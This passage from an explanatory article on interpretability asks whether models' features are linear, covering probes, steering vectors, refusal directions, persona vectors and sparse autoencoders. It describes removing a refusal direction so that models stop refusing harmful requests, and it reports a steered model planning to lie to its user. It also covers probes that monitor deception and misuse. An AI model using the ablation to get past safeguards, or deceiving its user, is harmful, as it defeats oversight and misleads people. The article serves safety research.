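| Linear probe, highest running average | 8.63% | 1.73% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 87.88% |
| Attention probe, highest average over ten tokens | 2.64% | 3.03% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 2.38% | 1.34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the request | 2.04% | 6.06% |

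The standard linear probe missed almost every attack in a long input because it averaged over hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a short harmful request made little difference. A linear probe that used the highest running average caught nearly all of them, so linearity wasn't the obstacle. However, it flagged 75 per cent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, while the attention probe that processed ten tokens at a time flagged only 11 per cent.

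Training on long inputs could also solve the problem. The ordinary attention probe missed 88 per cent of the attacks in long inputs without this training, and about 1 per cent with it. But it made training 22 times as expensive, so Kramár and colleagues looked for designs that could learn from short inputs alone. They concluded that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data to work across the situations in which it will be used. The differences between their best probes were too small to show which was best.

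These findings informed the probes that Google now uses to detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check the same requests, because Gemini already computes the activations they use. In tests, accuracy improved when Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the 8 per cent of requests that the probe classified with the least confidence.

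The same arrangement could reduce the burden of false alarms from a deception probe, and results on SHADE-Arena suggest that such a probe could be accurate enough to be worth running. At a 1 per cent false alarm rate, the best probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than Kimi K3 caught by reading the transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend using such probes to monitor any potentially risky model, but warn that false alarms may still be a problem in realistic deployments.

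## Do steering and representation engineering depend on linearity?

Steering depends on linearity more than probing does. A linear probe only has to classify activations that the model produces on its own. Steering adds the same vector to every activation, which works reliably only if that vector has a similar effect on each one.

Zou and colleagues introduced the name "representation engineering" in 2023 for a top-down approach that finds directions for high-level concepts such as honesty, then uses them to monitor or control a model. Monitoring requires no more than probing does, so the stronger assumption is needed mainly for control.

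### Adding a direction and removing it

To make a steering vector, researchers collect pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour they want to change. A common choice is a multiple-choice question with two different answers filled in, only one of which shows the behaviour. They record the activation at the answer in one layer and compute

s = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it.

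While the model runs, they add λs to its activations at that layer. The number λ sets the strength, and a negative λ suppresses the behaviour.

Researchers can also remove a direction, which is called projecting it out. They rescale s to length 1, call the result r, and replace each activation a with a − (a · r)r. The table shows both operations on two activations, with r = (1, 0).

| Activation | After adding −2r | After removing r |
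|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.5, 2) | (−1.5, 2) | (0, 2) |

Adding a fixed vector moves both activations by the same amount, so they remain 2.5 apart along r. Removing the component along r moves one by 3 and the other by 0.5, so both end up with a reading of zero. That reading isn't necessarily neutral, because if ordinary texts average 1 along r, zero is as far from average as 2.

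### What a fixed push assumes

Adding the same vector everywhere works as intended if it changes the feature by the same amount from every starting point, and if the change grows smoothly with the size of the vector. Additive linearity guarantees both for a one-dimensional feature. The later layers also have to turn the change into behaviour consistently, which they may not do even if the feature is perfectly linear. For example, raising an answer's score by 2 relative to the alternative increases its probability from 50 to 88 per cent, but only from 99 to 99.9 per cent. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) therefore measured the difference between two answers' scores instead of their probabilities.

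Tan and colleagues also distinguish local from global linearity. A smooth curve is almost straight over a short distance, so a vector that works on the kind of data it came from is evidence only for local linearity. If a feature has one direction everywhere, the vector should work in new settings too.

### One day later, on a circle

The days of the week show how a fixed push can fail. Place the seven days on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and 51.4 degrees between neighbours. Someone who wants a vector for "one day later" might subtract Monday from Tuesday:

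(0.623, 0.782) − (1, 0) = (−0.377, 0.782).

Thursday is at (−0.901, 0.434), an angle of 154 degrees. Adding the "one day later" vector moves it to about (−1.28, 1.22), which has an angle of 136 degrees and a length of 1.76. Wednesday is at 103 degrees, so the vector has moved Thursday backwards, towards Wednesday. The table gives the result for every starting day.

| Starting day | Movement around the circle | Nearest day afterwards | Length |
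|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 days forward | Tuesday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.58 days forward | Wednesday | 1.58 |
| Wednesday | 0.12 days forward | Wednesday | 1.86 |
| Thursday | 0.35 days back | Thursday | 1.76 |
| Friday | 0.80 days back | Thursday | 1.32 |
| Saturday | 1.15 days back | Friday | 0.63 |
| Sunday | 1.00 days forward | Monday | 0.25 |

Making the steering vector larger doesn't help, because doubling it moves Monday forward only 1.58 days, and much larger multiples move every day to near 116 degrees, where the closest day is Wednesday. Averaging over more examples doesn't help either. The average of all seven days is the centre of the circle, and so is the average of the seven days that follow them, so the steering vector, which is the difference between the two averages, is zero.

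Rotating by 51.4 degrees would move any day to the next. Subtracting the current day's vector and adding the next day's would also work, and Gurnee and colleagues edited character counts this way. In both methods the change depends on the starting day, which is compatible with additive linearity. Adding the same vector every time fails because the feature needs two dimensions.

Steering towards one particular value is much easier. Adding three times Tuesday's vector to an activation makes Tuesday the nearest day, whichever of the seven days it started from, but leaves the activation two to four times its usual length. Most safety uses are of this kind, since developers usually want more honesty or less sycophancy rather than a step along a scale. However, a large push can take activations outside the range that later layers normally handle, and strong steering is known to degrade a model's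 writing.

### Following the curve instead

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested steering on the loop that weekdays form in Llama 3.1 8B. They compared two routes from one day to another, a straight line and a curve fitted through the average activation for each day. At 50 points along each route, they replaced the model's activation with that point and recorded the probability the model gave to each day. They didn't add the vector between two days to a third.

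The model's answer moved through the days in order on the curved route, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours on the straight one. This may be because a straight route can pass close to the centre of the circle, where there is little information about the day. On the idealised circle, for example, the point halfway between Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.22).

Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve through the model's ordinary answers, each a set of probabilities, and added up how far the steered answers were from it. They did the same for months, letters and people's ages.

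| Task | Departure on the curved route | Departure on the straight route |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They then worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the model's answers change in the natural order. For weekdays, the paths they found matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the match was weaker, at 0.47 compared with 0.24. The search covered only 32 dimensions, taken from the subspace in which they had fitted the curve, so it could not have found a very different path outside those dimensions.

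The experiment shows a problem with steering at intermediate strengths, which matter if a developer wants to adjust a trait by degrees. It doesn't show that full-strength steering misses its target, because both routes end at the same point.

Straight-line steering can also have side effects. In Sarfati and colleagues' experiment on lists of numbers, it shifted the mean of the model's predictions but also widened their spread. Steering along the difference between two probes' weights caused a similar problem. Steering along a path that blended the probes for many different means kept the spread steady, though only for means between 300 and 500.

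To steer along a curve, researchers need examples labelled with the feature's values. Deception has no agreed scale, so developers can't yet apply this method to it.

### Is refusal one direction or several?

Steering's best-known success is controlling refusal. Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that a single direction in each chat model, computed as a difference between average activations, was necessary and sufficient for refusal. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

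Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that other directions also control refusal. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, these directions form cones of up to five dimensions. Each cone consists of all combinations of a few perpendicular vectors with non-negative weights, and any direction inside it affects refusal. They also found that perpendicular directions can interfere with one another, because changing one may alter how later layers express the other. Some directions remained independent even in a test that accounted for this.

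The original vector also appears to represent more than refusal. Removing it from Gemma 2 9B lowered the model's score from 61.1 to 52.8 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate vectors for 11 kinds of refusal. Some came from harmful requests, others from requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these vectors typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were close to perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, for both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of vector mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information.

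When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals largely disappeared, but the models still refused about 30 to 50 per cent of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety. This suggests that refusal is more than one feature, even though the effects of adding directions make it look like a single one.

A simple additive model accounts for both results. Let the first coordinate stand for refusing and the other two for different reasons to refuse. One kind of refusal has the vector u = (1, 1, 0) and another has v = (1, 0, 1), so their cosine is 0.5. Adding either vector raises the first coordinate by 1, so the language model refuses equally often. But removing u's direction from v leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), which keeps half of v's refusal coordinate. Joad and colleagues found a similar structure with sparse autoencoders, in which the kinds of refusal shared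 a core of dictionary entries and each also had some of its own.

The refusal case therefore counts against the idea that one direction holds a whole behaviour, but not against additivity, since we would expect the same pattern from a sum of several linear features.

### Persona vectors and the assistant axis

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used differences between average activations to find vectors for traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, which they called persona vectors. They used these vectors to monitor a model's character, steer it, and predict how further training would change it. They also tried adding the vector for an unwanted trait during training, so that the training data would put less pressure on the model to acquire that trait. The monitoring results are easier to trust in new settings than the steering results, because an activation's position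 along a vector can be a useful warning sign even if steering with that vector has uneven effects.

A related project in 2026 compared how several models represent many different characters. The characters varied most along one direction, which the researchers named the assistant axis because it measured how close the model was to its usual role as a helpful assistant. Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more willing to take on other identities, and pushing it further often made it write in a mystical, theatrical style. This change in the kind of behaviour is hard to reconcile with the claim that scaling changes only intensity. However, the largest pushes may simply have taken the activations outside their normal range.

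To keep models in their usual role, the researchers limited how far activations could drift along the axis. If the lower limit is 2, an activation with a reading of 3 is unchanged and one with a reading of 0.5 is raised by 1.5. Unlike adding a fixed amount to every activation, this leaves ordinary activations unchanged and moves the others only as far as the limit. It still requires the axis to keep the same meaning throughout a conversation, which the direction for factual answers in Gemma did not always do.

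### How often steering goes the wrong way

Studies of steering often report its average effect, which can hide large differences between inputs. Tan and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B on 40 sets of questions, mostly multiple-choice ones about personality and attitudes to AI risk. On several sets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun tested the same Llama model on 36 of these datasets, making each vector from 250 pairs and testing it on 500 other questions. Steering moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets.

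Part of the explanation is a bias toward particular answer letters or words, which can arise without curved features. Tan and colleagues found that steering often worked better when the desired answer had a particular letter, or was "yes" rather than "no", although they had balanced the examples used to make the vectors. Suppose a vector raises the score of the desired answer by 1 relative to the alternative, and also raises the score of A relative to B by 2. When the desired answer is A, its relative score rises by 3, and when it is B, its relative score falls by 1. If each is the desired answer equally often, half the inputs move the wrong way even though every effect is linear. Bias explained much of the variation on some datasets, but on others most of the variation remained unexplained.

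Braun identified two geometric signs that steering will be unreliable. The first is that the difference vectors from individual training pairs point in different directions. Steering worked better when these vectors roughly aligned with their average, which is the steering vector. When they point in different directions, they partly cancel out, which makes the steering vector shorter. The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones.

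The second sign is overlap along the steering vector between activations with and without the behaviour. Braun measured this as

d′ = |difference between the two averages| / √(average of the two variances).

If two groups have averages of 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group gives a d′ of 4, and a standard deviation of 2 gives a d′ of 1. Steering worked better on datasets with a higher d′.

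Braun concludes that unreliable steering comes from behaviours that a single direction approximates badly, but acknowledges that the evidence is correlational. The differences within pairs can also point in different directions when everything is linear. Suppose the behaviour contributes 1 along one axis, while the answer's letter contributes 3 or −3 along another. The differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), which average to (1, 0). Each difference has a cosine of only 0.32 with that average, even though the contributions add.

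Better training examples didn't solve the problem. Braun tried seven formats, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, and none was clearly best. Cosine similarities between vectors from different formats ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but the vectors tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Tan and colleagues likewise found that datasets that were easy to steer in Llama tended to be easy to steer in Qwen.

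Steering carried over fairly well to new instructions. Across datasets, the rank correlation between steering strength under the original prompts and under altered ones was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But steering vectors carried over less well when the model's unsteered behaviour differed between the two settings. This is a problem for safety work, because developers often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

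### What a working steering vector shows

If adding a vector changes a model's behaviour as intended, and random vectors of the same length don't, the later layers respond to movement in that direction. But this doesn't identify the direction along which the model stores the behaviour. Joad and colleagues' refusal vectors had very similar effects despite pointing in different directions, and a component shared by the vectors would be enough to explain that.

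Successful steering also doesn't show that a feature is linear. On the circle of weekdays, a push at right angles to Monday's vector and a tenth as long moves the activation 5.7 degrees towards Tuesday and changes its length by only half a per cent. The push therefore seems to work as a "later in the week" vector, but it fails when it is made larger or applied to Friday. Successful steering doesn't show that the model would ever make such a movement by itself either, because steering can produce activations that no ordinary text would.

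A failure to steer is equally hard to interpret. The feature may be curved, but the vector may also come from the wrong layer, contain a bias towards one answer, or average several behaviours that share a name.

Researchers can narrow down the explanation by applying the same vector to many inputs at several strengths, and by comparing the effects of adding a direction with those of removing it. They also need to report results for individual inputs. For example, steering a model to suppress its suspicion that it is being tested could lower suspicion on average but raise it in a third of the conversations. Researchers would need a separate measure of suspicion in each conversation to know which results to trust.

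## What do sparse autoencoders miss when a feature is not a single direction?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find features that nobody thought to look for, whereas probes and steering vectors start from a feature a researcher has chosen. But SAEs can represent features only as directions. When a feature is a curve, an SAE tends to keep the information but spread it over several dictionary entries, which makes the feature harder to recognise. SAEs also miss many other things, mostly for reasons that seem to have little to do with curves.

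### Where the assumptions enter

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into one number per dictionary entry, and a decoder, which turns those numbers back into an approximation of x. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this version:

encoder: fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

decoder: x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

loss: average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Entry i has a vector eᵢ that detects the feature, a vector dᵢ that adds it to the reconstruction, and a constant bᵢ that acts as a threshold. The decoder also adds a constant vector c. Training adjusts all of these to reduce the loss. The first part of the loss penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises large or numerous fᵢ, and λ sets the balance between them.

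| Part of the SAE | What it assumes | What happens if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| The decoder adds up the entries' contributions | Additive linearity | Interactions between features end up in the error or in extra entries |
| The encoder reads each entry with one weighted sum and a threshold | Something close to linear accessibility | Entries activate on the wrong inputs or stay at zero |
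| Each entry has one number and one fixed direction | One-dimensional features | Several entries share one feature |
| The loss penalises active entries | Only a few features are active at once | The SAE distorts or drops features that are active most of the time |

The sparsity penalty causes errors even when every assumption holds. Suppose a feature has strength s along a direction of length 1, and the SAE estimates that strength as f. The loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.5, the SAE estimates a strength of 3 as 2.75, and any strength below 0.25 as zero. Templeton and colleagues believed this effect, called shrinkage, significantly harmed their SAEs. Newer designs reduce it.

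The penalty can also lead an SAE to learn the wrong entries. Suppose "red" and "cube" have perpendicular directions and both are present with strength 1. Representing them with separate entries adds a penalty of 2λ. A single "red cube" entry that points halfway between them needs a strength of √2, so it adds a penalty of only 1.41λ. An SAE with spare entries can therefore lower its loss by giving common combinations their own entries, even if the model stores colour and shape separately.

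### The first large dictionaries

By early 2024, researchers had shown that SAEs could find understandable features in small language models, but not that the method would work on a commercial one. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

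Some entries responded to the same concept in several languages, and even in images, though the SAEs had trained only on text. Others responded to security flaws in code, flattery, secrecy, manipulation and biological weapons. To test whether an entry affected behaviour, the researchers set it to an unusual value and left the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged. When they raised the secrecy entry to five times its highest normal value, the model planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. When they asked the model to forget a word, it claimed it had, though it can't do this. Raising an entry for inner conflict made it reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget.

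Templeton and colleagues warned that they had not shown any of these entries to be useful for safety. We should expect a model trained on many stories of betrayal to represent betrayal, and an entry for deception may be active because the input describes a lie. The results support only the weak form of the linearity hypothesis.

### From entries to circuits

Researchers also use dictionary entries to trace how a model reaches an answer. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They estimated each entry's effect on the answer as

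attribution = fᵢ × (g · dᵢ),

where g describes how the score of "Sacramento", relative to "Albany", changes as the activation moves slightly in each direction. Then they turned the entries off one at a time to measure the effects directly. The five largest came from entries for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Looking at the most active entries would have missed most of this, since the California entry ranked only 97th by activity. The researchers described the example as somewhat cherry-picked.

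Like reading a network's weights one feature at a time, this method depends on additive linearity.

Later work connects entries in different layers into an attribution graph, which shows how some entries raise or lower the activations of others. Gurnee and colleagues made one for line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a crosscoder, a related kind of dictionary that covers several layers. In the graph, each step of the calculation appears as a group of entries that activates the next group, ending with the prediction of a line break.

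### What happens to a curve

That model represents the number of characters since the last line break as a position on a curve in six dimensions. Ten dictionary entries cover the count's 150 values. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and the ranges widen as the count rises. For most counts, two entries are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. Adding up the ten contributions reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks near the entries' directions.

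This splitting is called tiling, and the loss encourages it. Suppose a feature's values lie on a circle of radius 1, and the SAE reconstructs each point from the two nearest entries. For a point halfway between two entries, the penalty is λ divided by the cosine of half the angle between them. The penalty is 1.41λ with 4 evenly spaced entries, 1.08λ with 8 and 1.01λ with 24. Extra entries keep lowering the loss, even though they don't make the reconstruction more accurate.

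Gurnee and colleagues use the term "complexity tax" for the added complexity of describing a curve with many separate dictionary entries. In terms of curves, the model compares the character count with the line width by rotating one curve against the other. In terms of dictionary entries, the same comparison involves many connections between position entries and width entries. The researchers found the simpler description, but it took them a lot of time.

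Tiling is a problem for enumeration because the auditors would label the entries one at a time. Each of the ten entries could have a correct label, such as "35 to 55 characters into the line", without anyone noticing that the model compares the count with a limit.

A safety-relevant feature could be split across several entries in the same way. Suppose a model represents the likelihood that it is being tested along a curve, and three entries each cover part of it. Someone labelling them separately might call the first "formal instructions", the second "unlikely coincidences" and the third "exams". A monitor that used only the third would miss moderate likelihoods. Researchers could group entries with similar directions and study them together, but they would have to work out what each group does as well as what each entry responds to.

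### Can curves crowd out rarer features?

Entries that an SAE uses to represent a curve aren't available for other features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would become a serious problem. In their model, activations are sums of features in perpendicular subspaces, and an SAE divides its N entries among the features to minimize the loss. The i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α). The loss on a feature with n entries is proportional to n^−β, so when β is small, extra entries keep reducing the loss even after the feature has many.

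If α is smaller than β, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α,

features found ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so an SAE with ten times as many entries finds only five times as many features. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which only the most common feature was a manifold and β was far below α. In that case, an SAE with 100 million entries found 3 million features.

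They could not determine whether real SAEs behave this way, but several findings suggest that real SAEs don't. When they trained SAEs on points on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, adding entries kept lowering the loss up to at least 10,000 entries. When the points' distance from the centre varied, as it does for the weekday circles in language models, the loss stopped improving at about two entries per dimension.

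The encoder's threshold may explain the difference. An entry with a threshold of 0.8 is active within 37 degrees of its direction on a circle of radius 1, but within 66 degrees on a circle of radius 2. Because this range changes with intensity, an entry can't be confined to one stretch of the curve, and fine tiling stops helping.

Heavy tiling would also produce many dictionary entries that point in almost the same direction, but Michaud and colleagues found very few in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the character count took up ten of the 10 million entries in a dictionary.

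Their estimate of α, about 0.5 to 0.7, is less reassuring but seems to contain a mistake. They based it on how the activity of entries in two Gemma dictionaries falls off with rank. By their formula, the slopes they measured, −0.74 and −0.57, should equal −(1+α), which would make α negative and put it in the harmless range. Either way, the estimate assumes that each entry matches one feature, and tiling would break that assumption.

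### Each design finds the shapes it allows

SAE designs differ mainly in the encoder. JumpReLU sets an entry to zero unless its reading passes a learned threshold. TopK sets all but the k largest readings to zero. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that each rule limits the regions of activation space where an entry can be active, which limits the concepts a single entry can pick out.

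| Design | How it assumes concepts are arranged | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others | Concepts that no flat boundary can isolate |
| TopK | Concepts differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions | Detail in concepts with more than k dimensions |

They tested the first row with clusters of points in two dimensions and scored each entry by F1. This score combines the share of a concept's examples that an entry catches with the share of its activations that are correct. The best ReLU and JumpReLU entries scored a perfect 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could isolate, but never got above 0.5 on one that it couldn't. They tested TopK on five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions, and it explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension.

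Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE whose entries respond to the distance from learned reference points. It handled both tests, and its best entries also matched parts of speech in a small language model and object classes in an image model more cleanly than the other designs' best entries did. This SAE also relies on an assumption, that distance separates concepts, and Hindupur and colleagues don't claim it is the best design in general.

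The researchers built the geometry into these tests, so we know it caused the failure. Language models may be different, because an activation can contain hundreds of features at once, whereas Hindupur and colleagues studied concepts that exclude one another, such as noun and verb.

### Most features may simply be too rare

Even the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary was far from complete. The model could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60 per cent of them. About two thirds of the dictionary's entries never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use. Amodei's figure of more than 30 million features apparently includes the unused ones.

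In a July 2024 note published by Anthropic, Olah estimated how many features were missing beyond the 13 million found. The dictionary had entries for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about individual coffee shops and street corners. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred of these, so Olah inferred that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, and probably more.

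A sparse autoencoder can miss a feature because the concept is rare, even if the feature is a single direction. Templeton and colleagues checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own entries in the autoencoder's dictionary. They found that a dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency in the text reached roughly one divided by the number of entries in use. By that rule, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion entries in use. They thought that finding every feature this way would need more computing power than training the model.

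Olah's estimate assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature. A model might instead combine common features. For example, "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" together identify New York City. There would then be fewer features to find, but a list of individual features would leave out some of what the model knows.

Rare features may tend to be less linear, since Merullo and colleagues found that language models represent rare facts less linearly. So when a feature is missing from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, we can't tell from its absence alone whether the cause is rarity or nonlinearity.

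### SAEs also fail on data that is linear by construction

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial data with only linear features. They generated 100-dimensional activations by adding up features from a set of 3,200, each with its own random direction, with an average of 20 active at once. They then trained four SAE designs with 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active entries.

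When all features were equally common, three of the four sparse autoencoder designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, matched 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9 per cent. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four designs explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK found 43 per cent of the features and the others found 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

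The features were one-dimensional and additive, so neither curved features nor interactions between features can explain these failures. A dictionary can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well with the wrong directions, and training often produces such a dictionary. TopK's success in the first test shows that the right dictionary could be found.

This was a hard test for the encoder, though, because with 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, interference adds noise of roughly 0.45 to each reading, compared with a typical feature strength of about 1. The data satisfied additive linearity much better than linear accessibility.

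Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers usually judge its SAEs by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues checked these scores using SAEs with part of the dictionary fixed at random values or kept close to those values.

| Score, on Gemma 2 2B | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a language model can describe the entries | 0.90 | 0.87 |
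| Detecting concepts with a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Good scores on these measures therefore don't establish that an SAE has found the model's features. The mildest restriction still left room for learning, because it only required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. A direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it under that limit.

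### What is in the leftover error?

An SAE's error is the part of the activation that its reconstruction leaves out. If the SAE has no entry for some linear feature, the error contains that feature's contribution, and a linear map should predict that contribution from the activation. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), such a map predicted about half of the error, with a range of 15 to 72 per cent across SAEs. The size of the error was easier to predict, with a linear probe explaining 70 to 95 per cent of its variation, depending on the SAE.

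A good part of the error could therefore be ordinary linear features that the SAE hasn't learned. Engels and colleagues call the rest nonlinear error. Unlike the linear part, it stayed about the same size as the SAEs got wider, in tests on the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models with the number of active entries fixed. If this continues, larger dictionaries alone will not remove it. The researchers also trained a new SAE on each kind of error. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for linear error, and its entries were slightly harder to interpret.

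"Nonlinear" here describes how the SAE's error depends on the activation, so even a perfectly linear feature can produce nonlinear error. In the shrinkage example, the SAE reconstructs a feature of strength s with strength s − 0.25, or zero if s is below 0.25. The error equals s up to 0.25 and then stays at 0.25, which no linear map can reproduce.

But these encoder mistakes don't seem to be the main cause. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best entries. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but barely changed the nonlinear error. The remaining error could come from curved features, from activity too dense for a sparse code, or from a dictionary with the wrong directions, and the experiments don't separate these possibilities.

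### Why plain probes did better

If SAE entries match the concepts a model uses, a probe that relies on only a few of them should ignore accidental clues and work well on new data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by trying to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Their final test used new data sources, new jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) and harmless requests that looked harmful.

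An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 in training and over 0.999 on the new data. Probes that used a single SAE entry couldn't fit the training examples. Probes that used about 20 entries fit them and did well on similar requests, but were clearly worse than the linear probe on the new data. Training the SAE further on chat transcripts closed about half of the gap.

The plain probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly with a weighted sum, so nonlinear storage can't explain this result. The SAE lost some of the information the probe needed, which partly explains it. A linear probe trained on the SAE's whole reconstruction, so that it could draw on every entry, scored only 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations on familiar data, but 0.048 lower on new data.

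Smith and colleagues offer several other explanations. Harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, which would suit a probe that can use every dimension. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts imprecisely. Or its entries for accidental clues may be as clean as its entries for harmful intent, in which case limiting a probe to a few entries would not stop it from relying on those clues.

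Other comparisons found similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for settings where SAE probes should have an advantage. Several early results were promising, but the advantage disappeared when they compared the probes with stronger simple methods. According to Smith and colleagues, the SAE probes in that study did better only rarely, mainly when many of the training labels were wrong.

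### What dictionaries are still good for

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had used SAEs in an auditing exercise, replied that these probing experiments test the wrong thing. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better probes, because a classifier that uses few concepts does not necessarily generalise better than one that uses many. He thinks a fairer test would have people read descriptions of the dictionary's entries and choose which ones a classifier may use. Yoo and Skapars' deception probe improved when a language model made a similar choice, although it chose among directions of greatest variation rather than SAE entries.

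Marks expects interpretability to be most valuable where no dataset can isolate what one wants to detect. For example, a model that reports its own beliefs gives the same answers as one that repeats its users' beliefs whenever those beliefs agree. Labels for correct answers can't distinguish the two models, but looking at the features involved might.

Marks and others had tried this approach on a classifier that relied on gender when it shouldn't. They removed the entries related to gender, without needing examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too. In the auditing exercise, searching the training data by meaning was a strong alternative to SAEs. Marks concluded that some of these tasks had been easier than they looked, which weakens the case for interpretability in general as well as for SAEs.

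Smith and colleagues also found SAEs useful for spotting a flaw in their data. One of the dictionary entries that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected the data, which probably improved the plain probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues were able to find such flaws with simpler tools, but a dictionary can help researchers decide what to look for before they have a hypothesis, as it did in the line-breaking study.

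A dictionary can serve these purposes even if it is incomplete and splits curves into pieces, as long as someone uses other methods to check the hypotheses drawn from it. Listing every feature requires a much better dictionary, and Marks accepts that people who hoped SAEs would lead to a complete list have good reason to be disappointed.

Google DeepMind's team made SAE research a lower priority in 2025, but kept using SAEs to investigate puzzling behaviour and said it might return to the research if their main flaws could be fixed. The misuse detectors that Google has since put into Gemini are probes. The argument in Anthropic's 2026 risk reports doesn't require a complete list of the model's features.

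## What would have to change if linearity failed in larger models?

As Olah argued, the changes needed depend on which part of linearity fails. If features need several dimensions but their contributions still add, researchers can replace single directions with multidimensional units. If the contributions don't add, researchers need methods that don't assume fixed directions. But the more freedom a method has in how it reads activations, the harder it is to tell whether a result reflects the model or the method.

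### Larger units for features that still add

Probes need only a small change, which is to read two dimensions instead of one. The unusually strong Tuesday that set off the Monday detector is at (1.00, 1.25). A two-dimensional probe can divide that point's Monday score of 1.00 by its length of 1.6. This gives 0.62, the normal score for Tuesday, so the false alarm disappears. Someone who wants to delete the weekday can remove the whole plane instead of one line.

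Researchers have to find the right subspace. A common shortcut is to keep only the few dimensions along which the activations vary most. In Anthropic's July 2024 notes, Olah warned that the remaining dimensions may look like noise but still be essential, because a model's representation may curve through them in a way that keeps neighbouring values apart.

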